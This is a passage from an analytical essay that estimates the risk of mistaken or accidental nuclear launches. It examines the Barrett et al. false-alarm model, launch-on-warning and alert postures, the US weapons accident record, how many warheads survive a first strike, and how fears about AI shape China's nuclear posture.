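One of the paper's tables gives a median of 1% a year for top-level alarms from ordinary causes. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the median for launches is almost as high, at 0.9%, and leaders in the model launch after only a third to a half of top-level alarms. The table may show launches instead of alarms.

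### Why the number of alarms hardly matters

Halving the number of serious alarms barely changes the model's calm-period risk, because fewer alarms also mean less evidence that officers reliably dismiss them. The reconstruction gives these results.

| Serious alarms a year, both countries | Past alarms without promotion | Chance of promotion | Calm-period risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 | 63 | 1/65 | 0.87% |
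| 0.86 | 32 | 1/34 | 0.85% |
| 0.17 | 6 | 1/8 | 0.69% |

A tenfold cut in alarms reduces the risk by only a fifth. The model's own test of different alarm rates showed the same effect, more strongly when launches in calm periods were possible. With many alarms, the risk in calm periods approaches

1 / (37 years) × 1/3 ≈ 0.9% a year

so the estimate depends mostly on the length of the record and the assumed behaviour of leaders. Extending the record to 2026 would lower it to about 0.6%, provided that no alarm had reached a leader since 2012. The public might not know if one had, because NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm counts in the mid-1980s.

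The cancellation also weakens the test that Barrett and colleagues used to check their result. They calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch would justify rejecting an estimate above 8% a year, and their mean of 2% is well below that. But they had already used the same 37 years to estimate the chance of promotion in their model, so the model was unlikely to fail the test.

The model defines a serious alarm as one that a second type of sensor has confirmed, but according to Marsh's thesis, no sensor site confirmed any of the six serious alarms in NORAD's count. All six date from 1978 to 1980, and Marsh thought that under the procedures of 1985 NORAD would probably have stopped the process before it reached a threat assessment conference. The true rate of confirmed false alarms may therefore be much lower than 0.86 a year. But the six cases are little evidence of how officers would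 handle a confirmed alarm, which they would have much more reason to believe.

The general structure of the American warning system seems to have lasted. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a warning procedure that US Strategic Command issued in 2011. The procedure still relies on two types of sensor, although the conferences have new names, and it states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". A related system for regional missile attacks is designed to accept more false reports in exchange for speed, and it shares satellites and ground stations with the system that warns of attacks on North America. Operators of the regional system must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, but the site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. False reports might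 therefore become more common in a crisis, whereas the 2013 model holds the rate of minor alarms constant.

### How likely leaders are to launch

The chance that leaders would launch after a top-level alarm is poorly known, and no other input this uncertain affects the estimate as much. If leaders in calm periods launched after one such alarm in 100 instead of one in three, the calm-period risk would fall from 0.9% to about 0.03% a year.

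The model's averages may be too high. A leader who trusts the country's submarines to survive can wait for the first explosions and still retaliate. Marsh thought a president might hesitate even during a real attack, because decades of peace have made nuclear war seem unthinkable. If Russia still follows the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions, Russia's half of the calm-period risk almost disappears.

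In a top-level alarm, however, the military has by definition told the leader with high confidence that an attack is under way. The leader would have minutes to respond, and advisers might favour launching. The officers who dismissed past alarms were in a different position, since most of them could see that the data did not make sense. Research on how leaders decide under such pressure might narrow the range, but the model does not use most of it.

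The 2024 forecasts offer a rough comparison. In the reconstruction, top-level alarms happen about once every 22 years (0.046 a year). At that rate, the experts' figure of 0.22% a year for inadvertent use implies that leaders launch after about one in 20 of these alarms, and the superforecasters' 0.02% implies about one in 230. The actual chances implied are lower, because the forecasts cover all nuclear states and the model covers only two. A reader who finds a one-in-three chance of launch implausible on a calm day has good reason to prefer the forecasters' totals to the model's.

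The model's inconsistent treatment of the 1995 rocket, by contrast, lowers its risk estimate. When it estimates the chance of launch, the model counts the incident as a top-level alarm, which lowers the average from 1/2 to 1/3. When it estimates the chance of promotion, it assumes that no alarm has ever reached the top level. Counting the rocket both times would double the chance of promotion and raise the calm-period risk to about 1.8% a year. Leaving it out both times, as Podvig's doubts about Yeltsin's story might justify, would raise the risk to about 1.3%.

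Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They expect some of their probabilities to be too high, because uniform priors give a lot of weight to large values, but they also think the model may underestimate the total because it leaves out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to focus more on ranges and trends than on particular figures. In 2013 they also suspected that their crisis frequency was too high, because most of the data behind it came from the Cold War, but in 2016 Barrett wrote that events in Ukraine had potentially made a conventional war between Russia and American allies or partners more likely.

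### When the record no longer applies

When a state changes its nuclear posture, some of its past experience with alarms becomes irrelevant. Officers who dismissed 63 alarms when the plan was to wait for confirmation might treat the 64th differently if the plan is to launch before it is too late. If only a tenth of the past alarms are still a good guide, the model's chance of promotion rises from 1/65 to about 1/8, and the calm-period risk rises from 0.9% to about 7% a year. If none are, the calm-period risk is about 29% a year.

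Nobody should believe that last figure. It arises because the uniform prior is very pessimistic and there is no longer any evidence to correct it. The same thing happens with a state that has a new warning system. If China had the American rate of serious alarms and no record at all, the model would give it

0.86 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 21% a year

An estimate of relative risk that compared this figure with an American one would mostly measure how little outsiders know about China.

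China might not use the same safeguards. Jamestown's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes Chinese interest in combining data from different sensors and optimism that AI can separate real alarms from false ones. Both could undermine the practice of requiring two independent types of sensor to agree. A fault tree would then have to treat the two types as closer to a single safeguard than to two that must both fail.

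A posture change also ends the cancellation between alarms and evidence, which depends on the past and future sharing the same uncertain alarm rate. If the rate doubles from now on, perhaps because a state connects more sensors or lowers the threshold for an alarm, the past record stays the same and the risk doubles. Fewer future alarms would reduce the risk proportionally.

The multiplication still holds under a new posture. If a change doubles the chance that leaders would launch after a top-level alarm, it doubles the rate of mistaken launches, whether that rate was 2% a year or 0.02%. Analysts can therefore estimate the relative risk k for false alarms without knowing the absolute risk, if they can judge how much the change affects each step.

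Fear can affect several steps at once. Barrett argues that if Russian leaders worry about whether their forces would survive, they are more likely to answer a serious false alarm by launching. He also links Russian fear of an American first strike to a greater chance that Russia perceives a crisis, even when the United States does not. The 2013 model can't represent that link, because it treats the frequency of crises as independent of posture. Small effects would compound. If fear raised the frequency of crises, the chance of promotion and the chance of launch by 20% each, the risk from false alarms in crises would rise by

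1.2³ − 1 ≈ 73%

The model is more useful for ratios like this than for its estimate of 2% a year. The forecasters put the risk of inadvertent use at 0.02% to 0.22% a year. If all of that risk came from crises, a 73% increase in crisis risk would add between 0.015 and 0.16 percentage points. If crises accounted for half of it, as they do in the model, the increase would add about half as much.

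## Launch on warning and higher alert levels

A state that adopts launch on warning can launch its missiles in response to a warning of attack, where previously it could launch only after nuclear explosions. It has to decide how much evidence counts as a warning, and its leaders have to decide in time for the missiles to leave before the attack arrives. The missiles must also already be on alert.

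The change is greatest for a state that currently waits for explosions before retaliating. Even frequent false alarms from its satellites and radars are very unlikely to start a war, so its rate of false-alarm launches is close to zero. The relative risk k does not work here because calculating it would mean dividing by that rate, so analysts have to estimate the added rate directly.

A state can also keep the technical ability to launch on warning but decide not to use it. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) argues that this offers limited protection, because leaders could change their minds if the warning system reported a large attack. The 1994 agreement between the United States and Russia to aim missiles at the open ocean is also easy to reverse, because crews can reload the real targets within minutes (Kristensen and McKinzie, 2012, *Reducing Alert Rates of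 Nuclear Weapons*).

### More minutes or better evidence

The table shows how much decision time a state gains by acting on one type of sensor instead of waiting for satellites and radars to agree. It uses the most likely decision times that Barrett and colleagues assume and their average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm.

| Country and apparent attack | Minutes left after both types agree | Alarms still unresolved | Minutes left after one type reports | Alarms still unresolved |
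|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, land-based missile | 11 | 4.3% | 16 | 1.0% |
| Russia, submarine missile | About 0 | Nearly 100% | About 0 | Nearly 100% |
| United States, land-based missile | 15.25 | 1.3% | 20.25 | 0.3% |
| United States, submarine missile | About 0 | Nearly 100% | 3.25 | 40% |

Acting on one type of sensor gains five minutes against a land-based missile, which cuts the share of unresolved alarms by about three quarters. In general, every 2.4 minutes lost doubles that share.

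This makes launch on warning look safer than it is. If Russia waits for both types of sensor, a false alarm has to fool the second type as well as outlast the deadline. Let q be the share of false alarms that the second type wrongly confirms. The share that reaches the deadline unresolved is then q × 4.3% if Russia waits and 1.0% if it does not. Waiting is safer as long as

q < 1.0 / 4.3 ≈ 24%

The American record suggests q is far lower than this. Only about 3% of the possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and according to Marsh's thesis, no sensor site had confirmed any of those. An alarm over a real rocket, such as the Norwegian one in 1995, is an exception because both types of sensor would detect it, and the extra minutes would help more than the confirmation. The comparison also assumes leaders are equally willing to launch in both cases. If they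 trusted a single sensor less, the gap would narrow.

Russia gains the five minutes only when the missile has a long way to fly. If a submarine launches from close to Russia's coast, acting on one type of sensor saves no time but still means relying on weaker evidence. A state that adopts launch on warning because it fears an attack with very little warning may therefore face the extra false alarms without gaining any time.

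In Podvig's timelines for 2006, geography gives the United States more warning than Russia. In most scenarios, American satellites and radars would both have detected a Russian attack 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and might get confirmation from a second source with only 10 minutes left. Podvig believes the Soviet Union dealt with its shorter warning time by assuming that an attack would come only in a crisis, when it would have time to disperse its mobile launchers and move its leaders into bunkers. If so, Russia does not rely on launch on warning in peacetime, and most of the danger from its posture arises in crises.

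Fear of AI could undermine that solution. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one study, two researchers from the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A faster American decision would not shorten a missile's flight, so the times in the table would stay the same. But it might leave China less time to notice preparations and hide its launchers. A state that had planned to get ready during a crisis might respond by staying ready all the time.

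American experts disagree about whether alert missiles give a president more time or less. A group that includes General James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, thinks alert forces severely constrain a president. Kristensen and McKinzie quote the group as saying that warning officers may have three minutes to assess an alarm, commanders 30 seconds to brief the president, and the president at most 12 minutes to decide. Keith Payne, who helped write the Pentagon's 2001 nuclear review, told Congress that land-based missiles give a president the most time because they can launch so promptly.

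Payne is right if the plan is to launch before impact. Silo crews need about two minutes to launch and submarine crews about twelve, so an order to the silos can wait about ten minutes longer. But a president prepared to absorb the attack and retaliate from submarines would not have to decide within minutes.

### The posture runs in the 2013 model

Barrett and colleagues used their model to test two ways of reducing the risk. In one, the United States and Russia keep their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that a submarine's missile would take as long to arrive as a land-based one. In the other, both countries lower their alert level half the time. The table gives the median annual chance of a mistaken launch by either country.

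| Posture | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One state keeps its submarines far away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both states keep their submarines far away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One state lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both states lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the model, moving submarines farther away gives officers longer to resolve each false alarm, though alarms remain just as frequent. For Russia, the share of apparent submarine attacks still unresolved at the deadline falls from nearly 100% to about 1%. Since minor alarms can reach leaders only in a crisis, almost all the benefit comes in crises, where the risk falls tenfold. The other side has to believe that the submarines have moved, which would be hard to verify.

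In their model runs on alert levels, Barrett and colleagues assume that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while the country that receives it is at lowered alert. If each country contributes half the risk, the total risk falls by a quarter when one of them spends half its time at lowered alert, and by half when both do. These reductions follow almost directly from the assumption, so the runs are not independent evidence that lower alert is safer.

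### Reading the runs backwards

Fear of AI would push states toward shorter decision times and higher alert, so the runs have to be read in reverse. Read that way, the submarine run implies that losing the long warning time triples the risk, from 0.3% to 0.9%, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.8 because the published medians have only one significant figure. The alert run implies that going from half-time to full-time alert in both countries multiplies the risk by 1.8, or by 2 before rounding.

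Reversing the runs is arithmetically valid, because the model's result for a posture does not depend on how a state arrived at it. The reversed runs also show that shortening decision time matters most, since risk in the model rises exponentially as decision time shrinks but only in proportion to the time spent on alert.

Both countries can launch before impact in every run, so comparing the runs cannot isolate the risk that launch on warning adds. Each country requires warnings from two types of sensor in calm periods, but only one in a crisis. The 0.3% risk that remains when submarines are far away therefore includes any risk from launch on warning.

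The reversed runs also leave out what happens during the change. A state that has just raised its alert level has no record of handling alarms under the new rules, and in the model such a record makes a large difference. Barrett and colleagues assume that an opponent cannot tell when a state's alert level is low, but an opponent might well notice a state raising it and respond.

### Adding a third state

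A simple way to estimate what launch on warning adds is to imagine a third country that adopts it and has the same risk as the other two. The model's median of 0.9% a year covers two countries, or 0.45% each, so three would have

3 × 0.45% = 1.35% a year

The new posture adds 0.45 percentage points and multiplies the risk of mistaken launches by 1.5.

Medians can't strictly be added like this, and the submarine runs show how large the error can be. Once both countries keep their submarines far away, the total risk is 0.3%, and nearly all of it comes from calm periods because the risk from crises is only 0.03%. Before the move, the risk from crises was also 0.3%. Adding that to the risk from calm periods gives about 0.6%, but the model's median for the total was 0.9%. Means can be added, and with them the risk in the example rises from 2% to 3%. The ratio is 1.5 with either medians or means,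 because the example assumes that all three countries are alike.

China is the obvious candidate for the third country, but it is a doubtful match. Its launch-on-warning capability is also unfinished. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon expects China to keep refining it and training with it for the rest of the decade.

| What the example assumes | What is known about China | Effect on the added 0.45 points |
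|---|---|---|
| Alarms are as frequent as American ones around 1980 | China publishes no counts, and its satellites are fairly new | Unknown, perhaps upward at first |
| Two types of sensor must agree in calm periods | China has both types but probably no firm rule | Upward |
| Missiles are armed and ready all the time | Most warheads are probably in storage, though more than 100 new silos probably hold missiles | Downward |
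| Leaders are as likely to launch as in the model | China promises not to use nuclear weapons first | Perhaps downward |
| Crises and nearby submarines are as common as between the United States and Russia | No comparable estimate exists | Unknown |
| The other two countries do not react | Alert levels have tended to rise and fall together | Upward |

China has the equipment for a two-sensor rule. Besides its early-warning satellites, it has large radars that can probably detect incoming missiles thousands of kilometres away, according to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's report. If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive and the satellite alert came after about four, China would have about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide how to respond, and send the order.

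But Jamestown finds that Chinese writers put speed first. In 2025, an official at a Rocket Force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed the command system. A 2018 analysis of 904 technical Chinese writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack. And if China merges data from several sensors into a single assessment, as its researchers want, officers may be unable to tell whether two sensors independently detected a missile or a false reading from one sensor produced the warning.

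Some Chinese commentators have also urged caution. In 2021, a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms become more likely when all the major powers raise their readiness. Published research is an imperfect guide to the rules that Chinese officers follow, and Jamestown does not claim high confidence about them.

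Better sensors may not help. Barrett suggests that the United States should consider encouraging Russia to repair its warning system, because gaps in coverage make it harder to rule out an attack. Podvig opposes such help because he thinks a sudden upgrade would raise officers' confidence in the system more than it improved the system's performance. The value of better sensors probably depends on how much a state relies on its warnings. Poor sensors are dangerous if a state would launch on warning, but fairly harmless if it waits for explosions before it retaliates. China is moving from waiting for explosions to launching on warning while its warning equipment is still new.

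The 0.45-point estimate also depends on the model's doubtful assumption that leaders would often act on a false alarm. Forecasters in the 2024 survey put the total probability of inadvertent use at 0.02% to 0.22% a year. If the United States and Russia account for nearly all of this risk in equal shares, each contributes 0.01% to 0.11%, and a similar third country would add the same amount. This range is more believable than 0.45 points, although China's contribution could fall outside it.

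Multiplying the risk of inadvertent use by 1.5 raises the total risk of nuclear use by less, because inadvertent use makes up about 38% of the total in the experts' estimates and 17% in the superforecasters'. The total rises by a factor of 1.19 for the experts and 1.08 for the superforecasters. The same survey's answers about ending American launch on warning imply factors of 1.25 and 1.03. Those answers concern a different country and a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths, but they suggest that the third-country example is about the right size.

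### How alerts spread

The example leaves out how a state's alert level affects those of its rivals. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, the United States and Russia each keep missiles ready because the other does. They add that a large power's alert forces can push a smaller rival to raise its own alert level or, in China's case, to build mobile missiles.

During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces were on alert for almost the same 30 days as American ones. Readiness can also fall on both sides. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships. Eight days later, the Soviet Union announced that it would remove such weapons from its own fleet. The Cold War was ending, so both governments had other reasons to take these steps, but the timing suggests they were responding to each other.

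Even a moderate response can add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that one state raises its readiness by 10 points and that each state answers any rise by the other with a rise half as large. The increases across the two states are then

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points

which is twice the original change. If each response were four-fifths as large, the total would be 50 points. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably varies with the state of relations. The brief American alert during the Middle East war of October 1973 did not lead to a crisis like the one over Cuba.

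Alerts can also change the evidence needed to report an attack. Barrett and colleagues cite a study of Russian forces that suggests satellite data may matter less once those forces are on high alert. The warning system can then report a missile attack from radar data alone, although it may apply stricter criteria and track the object for longer. A rival's alert can therefore lower the standard of evidence when officers are most ready to believe an alarm, and the rival may not know that this has happened. Barrett writes that Soviet leaders in 1983 temporarily mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for cover for a nuclear strike.

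Raising readiness in a hurry weakens safeguards inside a country's own forces. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that during the Cuban missile crisis, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service before completing the usual safety checks. This weakened the protection against an unauthorised launch.

A state could avoid such a rush by keeping its missiles ready permanently, but its crews would then have to look after armed weapons every day. Even experienced forces make mistakes with these. In 2007, an American bomber crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country by mistake, and in October 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 land-based missiles for 45 minutes. Neither incident came close to causing a launch, but during a crisis, officers might have suspected sabotage when the missiles stopped responding.

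### Whether readiness prevents attacks

The case for readiness is that it makes a first strike pointless. If a state can launch its missiles before they are destroyed, an attacker will hit empty silos and still suffer retaliation. Podvig notes that readiness also reduces the state's own temptation to fire first in a crisis, because even vulnerable missiles have a chance of escaping an attack.

Kristensen and McKinzie tested how much deterrence depends on alert. They imagined that the United States and Russia had taken all their missiles off alert in 2012 and that one of them then launched a surprise attack with two warheads aimed at each silo. About 88 American or 37 Russian warheads would have survived in silos, depending on which country was attacked. Using a Defense Department model, they calculated that 37 warheads of 300 kilotons each, fired at American cities, could cause more than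 115 million casualties. They conclude that no sane attacker would take the risk.

Their argument is strong for the two largest arsenals but weaker for China, which has far fewer warheads. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese-language sources and concludes that China is expanding its arsenal mainly out of concern about whether its forces would survive American attacks and missile defences. Chinese planners who share that concern have more reason than Russian planners to want missiles they can launch before an attack lands.

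Even so, deterrence would have to prevent a substantial share of deliberate nuclear use to offset the extra false-alarm risk. The experts put deliberate use at 0.18% a year. If a third country's launch on warning adds 0.11 percentage points, it would have to prevent about three-fifths (0.11/0.18) of all deliberate use in the world to break even. On the superforecasters' figures, which are 0.09% for deliberate use and 0.01 points for the addition, it would have to prevent about a ninth. A disarming attack on China is only one of many ways deliberate use could happen, so preventing three-fifths is implausible, while preventing a ninth is possible but optimistic.

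### The race to re-alert

Governments have usually rejected lower alert levels because raising them again could be dangerous. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 concluded that taking missiles off alert could give an enemy "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". In 1998 the British government made a similar argument for always having a submarine at sea, because sending one out during a crisis could make the crisis worse.

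The danger depends on how many warheads each missile carries. Suppose two countries each have ten missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. The first country to get two missiles ready could destroy all ten of the other's, so both would have a strong reason to hurry and to fire first. If each missile carried only one warhead, a country that fired all ten could destroy at most five of the other's, and being first would help much less.

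Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man" because a similar race could happen today. The United States and Russia already plan to send out more submarines and load more warheads in a crisis, and each could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. They also point out that the alert reductions after 1991 harmed no one, despite warnings at the time.

This answers only part of the objection. A country that starts a crisis with no ready warheads might be disarmed if it is a few hours slow, a risk that countries with about 900 ready warheads each do not face. The reductions of the 1990s also happened while relations were good, and no crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis has tested them.

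Hiding nuclear weapons may be a way around the problem, because a well-hidden weapon is fairly safe at low readiness. Britain's patrolling submarine has been at several days' notice to fire since 1998, but an enemy would still have to find it before attacking it. Fear that AI will make submarines easier to find therefore weakens one of the best arguments for lowering alert levels.

### Lowering alert in secret

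Podvig proposes to avoid the race by hiding the alert level. A state would keep its missiles off alert most of the time, return them to alert regularly, and never reveal whether they were on alert. An enemy planning a surprise attack would have to assume that every missile was ready. During a false alarm, usually no missiles would be available for immediate launch, which would give officers time to discover the error.

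Podvig prefers this to keeping fewer missiles permanently on alert. Some proposals would have left the United States and Russia with about 500 alert warheads each. He calculates that fewer Russian missiles would then survive an American first strike than would have from the 2005 force, so Russia would have as much reason as before to launch on warning, and a mistaken launch of 500 warheads would still be a catastrophe.

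In the 2013 model, keeping missiles off alert half the time in both countries roughly halves the risk. If both kept them off alert throughout calm periods, only the risk from crises would remain, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Neither country would need a treaty or inspections. The change would mainly affect land-based missiles, because crews no longer keep bombers loaded and ready.

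Because of the scheme's secrecy, an opponent has to assume full alert and has no reason to lower its own level. Podvig's method therefore reduces the danger from a state's own false alarms but does not stop alerts from spreading between rivals.

It also works only while the lowered alert stays secret. Barrett and colleagues recommend that states continually test whether an outsider could detect the lowered alert, because a rival that learned to do so first would know when to strike. A state that believes AI can find its mobile launchers may also believe that AI can detect when its missiles are off alert, and would then be reluctant to try the scheme.

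## Larger arsenals

A state that can't rely on hiding its weapons can build more of them. Extra weapons raise the risk of nuclear use because crews have to store, move and guard each one, and any of them could burn, fall or be stolen. But a state that expects many of its weapons to survive an attack has less reason to launch before the attack lands.

### Accidents per weapon

The simplest model of accidents multiplies the number of weapons, N, by a fixed accident rate, a:

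accidents a year = a × N

The unit for a is accidents per weapon-year, where a weapon-year is one weapon kept for one year. The economist Oskar Morgenstern reasoned similarly when he wrote that the "sheer numbers of weapons" made an accidental nuclear explosion virtually certain some day.

The American record allows a test. The Pentagon listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, and officially there have been none since. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints the list with comments. Yearly stockpile totals come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* up to 1961 and from the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) after that. The last column shows how the 32 accidents would have been distributed over time at a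 constant rate per weapon.

| Period | Average stockpile | Weapon-years | Accidents | Accidents per 10,000 weapon-years | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1955 | 1,100 | 6,900 | 5 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 1956–1959 | 7,200 | 28,900 | 14 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 1960–1968 | 27,500 | 247,100 | 12 | 0.49 | 7.6 |
| 1969–1980 | 26,200 | 313,900 | 1 | 0.03 | 9.7 |
| 1981–2013 | 13,400 | 441,500 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 |

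The model fits the US accident record badly. The United States had 14 accidents in four years with about 7,200 weapons, then one accident in twelve years with more than three times as many weapons. All five accidents in the first row happened in 1950, when the country had about 300 weapons.

What the military did with the weapons mattered much more. Of the 32 accidents, 27 involved aircraft. In the early 1960s, up to 16% of the B-52 bomber force was in the air at any time, armed and ready to attack. These airborne alert flights led to the crashes at Goldsboro in North Carolina (1961), Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968). The Pentagon ended airborne alert in 1968, citing the accidents, the cost, and the arrival of long-range missiles that could do part of the bombers' job.

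Airborne alert can't explain the whole decline, because the rate per weapon had already fallen tenfold between the late 1950s and the 1960s. Smaller changes in practice also helped. *DoD nuclear mishaps*, Reese's report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, explains how bombs fell from American bombers over New Mexico in 1957 and South Carolina in 1958. Crews removed a safety pin for takeoff and landing so that they could jettison the bomb in an emergency, but with the pin out, a single fault in the rack could release it. Later racks had a lock that the crew could open and close from the cockpit.

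Having fewer weapons does not prevent lapses either. In 2007, when the stockpile was less than a quarter of its 1980 size, a bomber flew with six nuclear-armed missiles by mistake. *Broken Arrows* (2009), a study of radiation hazards from warhead accidents, notes that the safety rules required crews to remove the warheads before attaching the missiles to the bomber.

The official count is doubtful. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear accidents, calls the figure of 32 "completely arbitrary". He obtained a Pentagon document listing about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. The official list has 21 for the same period. Many of the 1,000 were trivial, but some were worse than accidents on the official list. For example, the official list omits a January 1961 fire that engulfed a hydrogen bomb under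 a fighter at Lakenheath in England.

Any early accidents missing from the record would make the decline steeper, and any missing later ones would make it smaller. But if the rate had stayed at its 1960s level, there would have been about 37 serious accidents between 1969 and 2013, and officials would have to have hidden or overlooked nearly all of them.

### From an accident to a nuclear explosion

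None of the 32 accidents caused even a partial nuclear explosion, although the conventional explosive in some of the bombs did go off. Reese explains that to start a nuclear explosion, detonators all around the explosive have to fire at the same moment so that it squeezes the nuclear material evenly. A fire or a fall sets the explosive off at one point, which blows the weapon apart and may scatter plutonium. Newer weapons also have switches that close only on a unique signal, and other vital parts that fail before the switches do in a fire or crash, which disables the weapon.

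Older weapons had less protection. At Goldsboro, one of the two bombs that fell from the bomber went through every arming step except the last, and a single switch prevented the explosion. Schlosser says inspectors later found that other switches of the same type were defective.

With no nuclear explosions in 32 accidents, the uniform prior used earlier gives a 1/34 chance, or about 3%, that the next accident causes one. That is probably far too high for modern weapons, but it gives a cautious upper figure. Schlosser thinks 16 of the 32 accidents could never have caused a nuclear explosion. Leaving them out barely changes the annual chance of an accidental explosion, because it halves the accident rate but nearly doubles the chance per accident.

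China is on course to add about 400 warheads between 2024 and 2030. At the American accident rate for 1969 to 2013, they would add

400 × (1 / 755,000) × (1/34) ≈ 0.002% a year

to the chance of an accidental explosion. At the rate of the 1960s they would add about 0.06% a year. Flying weapons around routinely could therefore matter far more than owning 400 more of them. The same sum for the 3,748 warheads that the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) counted in September 2023 gives about 0.015% a year at the recent rate. Whether American rates apply to China is unknown, since China publishes no accident record.

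An accidental launch, however, counts as nuclear use here even if nothing explodes. According to the Center for Defense Information, *Newsweek* reported that President Kennedy was told of two nuclear-tipped anti-aircraft missiles launched by mistake. Neither launch is on the official list.

The risk of an unauthorised launch depends on how many crews have weapons they could physically fire and how good the locks on those weapons are, rather than on the number of warheads. Putting extra warheads on missiles already in service adds no crews, while filling 100 new silos may add many.

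### How many weapons survive

The case for a larger arsenal is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an attack destroys each warhead with a 90% chance, independently of the others. A state with 100 warheads can expect 10 to survive, and a state with 300 can expect 30. If its planners want at least 20 survivors, the smaller force has about a 0.2% chance of providing them and the larger one about 98%. The chance that nothing survives is

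0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 38,000

for the smaller force and about one in 50 trillion for the larger.

These probabilities are this small only if each warhead's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attack cuts off the command network, so that no surviving warhead receives an order to fire. Increasing the arsenal from 100 to 300 warheads would then triple the expected number of usable survivors, but the chance of no retaliation would stay at about 5%.

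Shared failures do happen. In 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles, and officials suspected that a single failed computer component was the cause (Associated Press, 2010). If each missile had independently had a 1% chance of losing contact, the chance of losing contact with all 50 at once would have been 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The Air Force said it could still have launched the missiles, so the backups evidently did not share the fault.

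Warheads on the same missile are also lost together. If the 300 warheads are on 100 missiles, three to each, an attacker has only 100 targets, and the chance of total loss returns to one in 38,000.

Having more weapons helps a state against an enemy that finds launchers one at a time, but much less against a tracking method that finds the whole fleet or a cyber attack on the command network. Those are the threats that people most often expect AI to make possible.

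### Fewer warheads, the same fear

If larger arsenals make states less anxious to launch early, reductions might make them more anxious, or at least not help. The survival estimates behind Podvig's criticism of a cut to about 500 alert warheads on each side support this.

Against a silo, he assumes two accurate warheads, each 90% reliable, with a 5% chance that the first explosion destroys the second warhead. The chance of destroying the silo is then

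1 − (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 98.5%

For mobile launchers, he assumes that most are in their garrisons and that the attacker waits until it has located the rest.

| Russian force | Land-based missiles | Expected survivors | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was in 2005 | 524 | 7.4 | 1.4% |
| About 500 warheads, mostly in silos | 140 | 2.0 | 1.4% |
| About 500 warheads, with most missiles mobile | 329 | 4.1 | 1.2% |

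The cut hardly changes the share of the force that survives, so a smaller force has fewer surviving weapons. Podvig concludes that the cut would not by itself reduce the risk of an accidental launch.

Podvig's figures only weakly support building more, though. Doubling the 2005 force at the same survival rate would have added about seven surviving missiles, while one more submarine at sea would have protected 16. He assumes that no Russian submarine survives, because Russia did not patrol regularly and the attack would destroy its boats in port. He says that more patrols, or spreading warheads over more missiles with one on each, would make a disarming attack much harder, but he thought the Russian military was very unlikely to do either.

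Rodriguez (2019) reaches a very different total from Podvig's in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?* She expects 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads and 990 to 1,500 American ones to survive. Russia had fewer deployed warheads in 2019 than in 2005, so the size of its arsenal can't explain the gap. She guesses that at least 60% of the weapons on Russian bombers would survive, and 10% to 100% of those on submarines, whereas Podvig counts neither. Both results depend more on where the weapons are during the attack than on how many there are.

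### Whether a small arsenal needs to grow

Cunningham and Fravel (2015) argued in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate could press it either to expand its force or to adopt a posture such as launch on warning. If a larger force can substitute for launch on warning, a build-up could reduce the risk of China launching on a false alarm. China is doing both, so the build-up has at most slowed or limited its move toward launch on warning.

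China may also need fewer surviving weapons to deter an attack than the usual theory implies. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" each time. He infers that China's standard for deterrence is very low. He explained in an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, that China relies on an attacker never being confident of destroying every weapon. By that standard, raising the expected number of surviving weapons from 10 to 30 adds little deterrence. But AI could undermine this uncertainty, because better tracking might make an attacker confident.

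### How a rival may read the growth

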